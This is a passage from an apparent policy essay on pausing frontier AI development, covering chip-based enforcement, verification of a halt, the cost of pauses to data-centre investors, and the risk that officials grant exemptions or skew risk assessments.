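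Features built into the chips could instead enforce the agreement. Some chips might need a licence to operate, and others might be unable to join large clusters. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that RAND thinks these features could take several years to develop and deploy, although another group thought prototypes of a more flexible design could be ready after about 18 months of concerted work. The AI Futures Project suggests refitting existing chips so that they can only run finished models. It warns that without such preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips.

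Even a perfect chip count would not reveal a better training method that researchers had found on a small computer, or training data that a company had stored before the halt. Governments can start working on ways to verify the rest before they agree to stop. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions, two years before the treaty that required those measurements came into force.

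Until these tools are ready, the United States might have to slow its developers alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that the slowdown could last about a year at most before China caught up. That is longer than the current American lead, which it estimates at four to eight months, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models and methods to copy.

### Investors and exceptions

Investors may not want to pay for a $55 billion site if an official can stop its main use, though a short pause with clear terms would probably deter few. If a pause would cost the owner $1.3 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $130 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the site's price. If investors also expect the pause to lower rents by 20 per cent for five years, the expected loss rises to about 2.2 per cent a year. That would seriously deter an owner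 who already pays 8 per cent a year for money. Publishing a condition for resuming work would therefore reassure investors more than a slightly larger payment would.

Parekh points out that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not.

I think the greater danger is that officials will waive the rule as soon as it becomes expensive.

Ten of the 21 projects affected by the 2014 pause on virus research received exemptions. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was overtaking it.

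Rules that depend on judgement are the easiest to manipulate. The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule is a cap on each company's estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps 1 per cent a month. With three companies at that limit, the total risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. The group still considers this better than development at full speed, for which it uses a risk of 75 per cent as an example. But it concedes that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a government could use biased assessments to punish companies it disliked. Rules that set a fixed share of compute or a minimum age for models are cruder, but breaches are much easier to prove.

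Officials will sometimes have a good reason to make an exception, such as solid evidence that a rival is about to overtake them. The agreement could name that exception in advance and require a published vote to use it. Hastings-Woodhouse would have people outside the teams that build the models track rivals, since the builders could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
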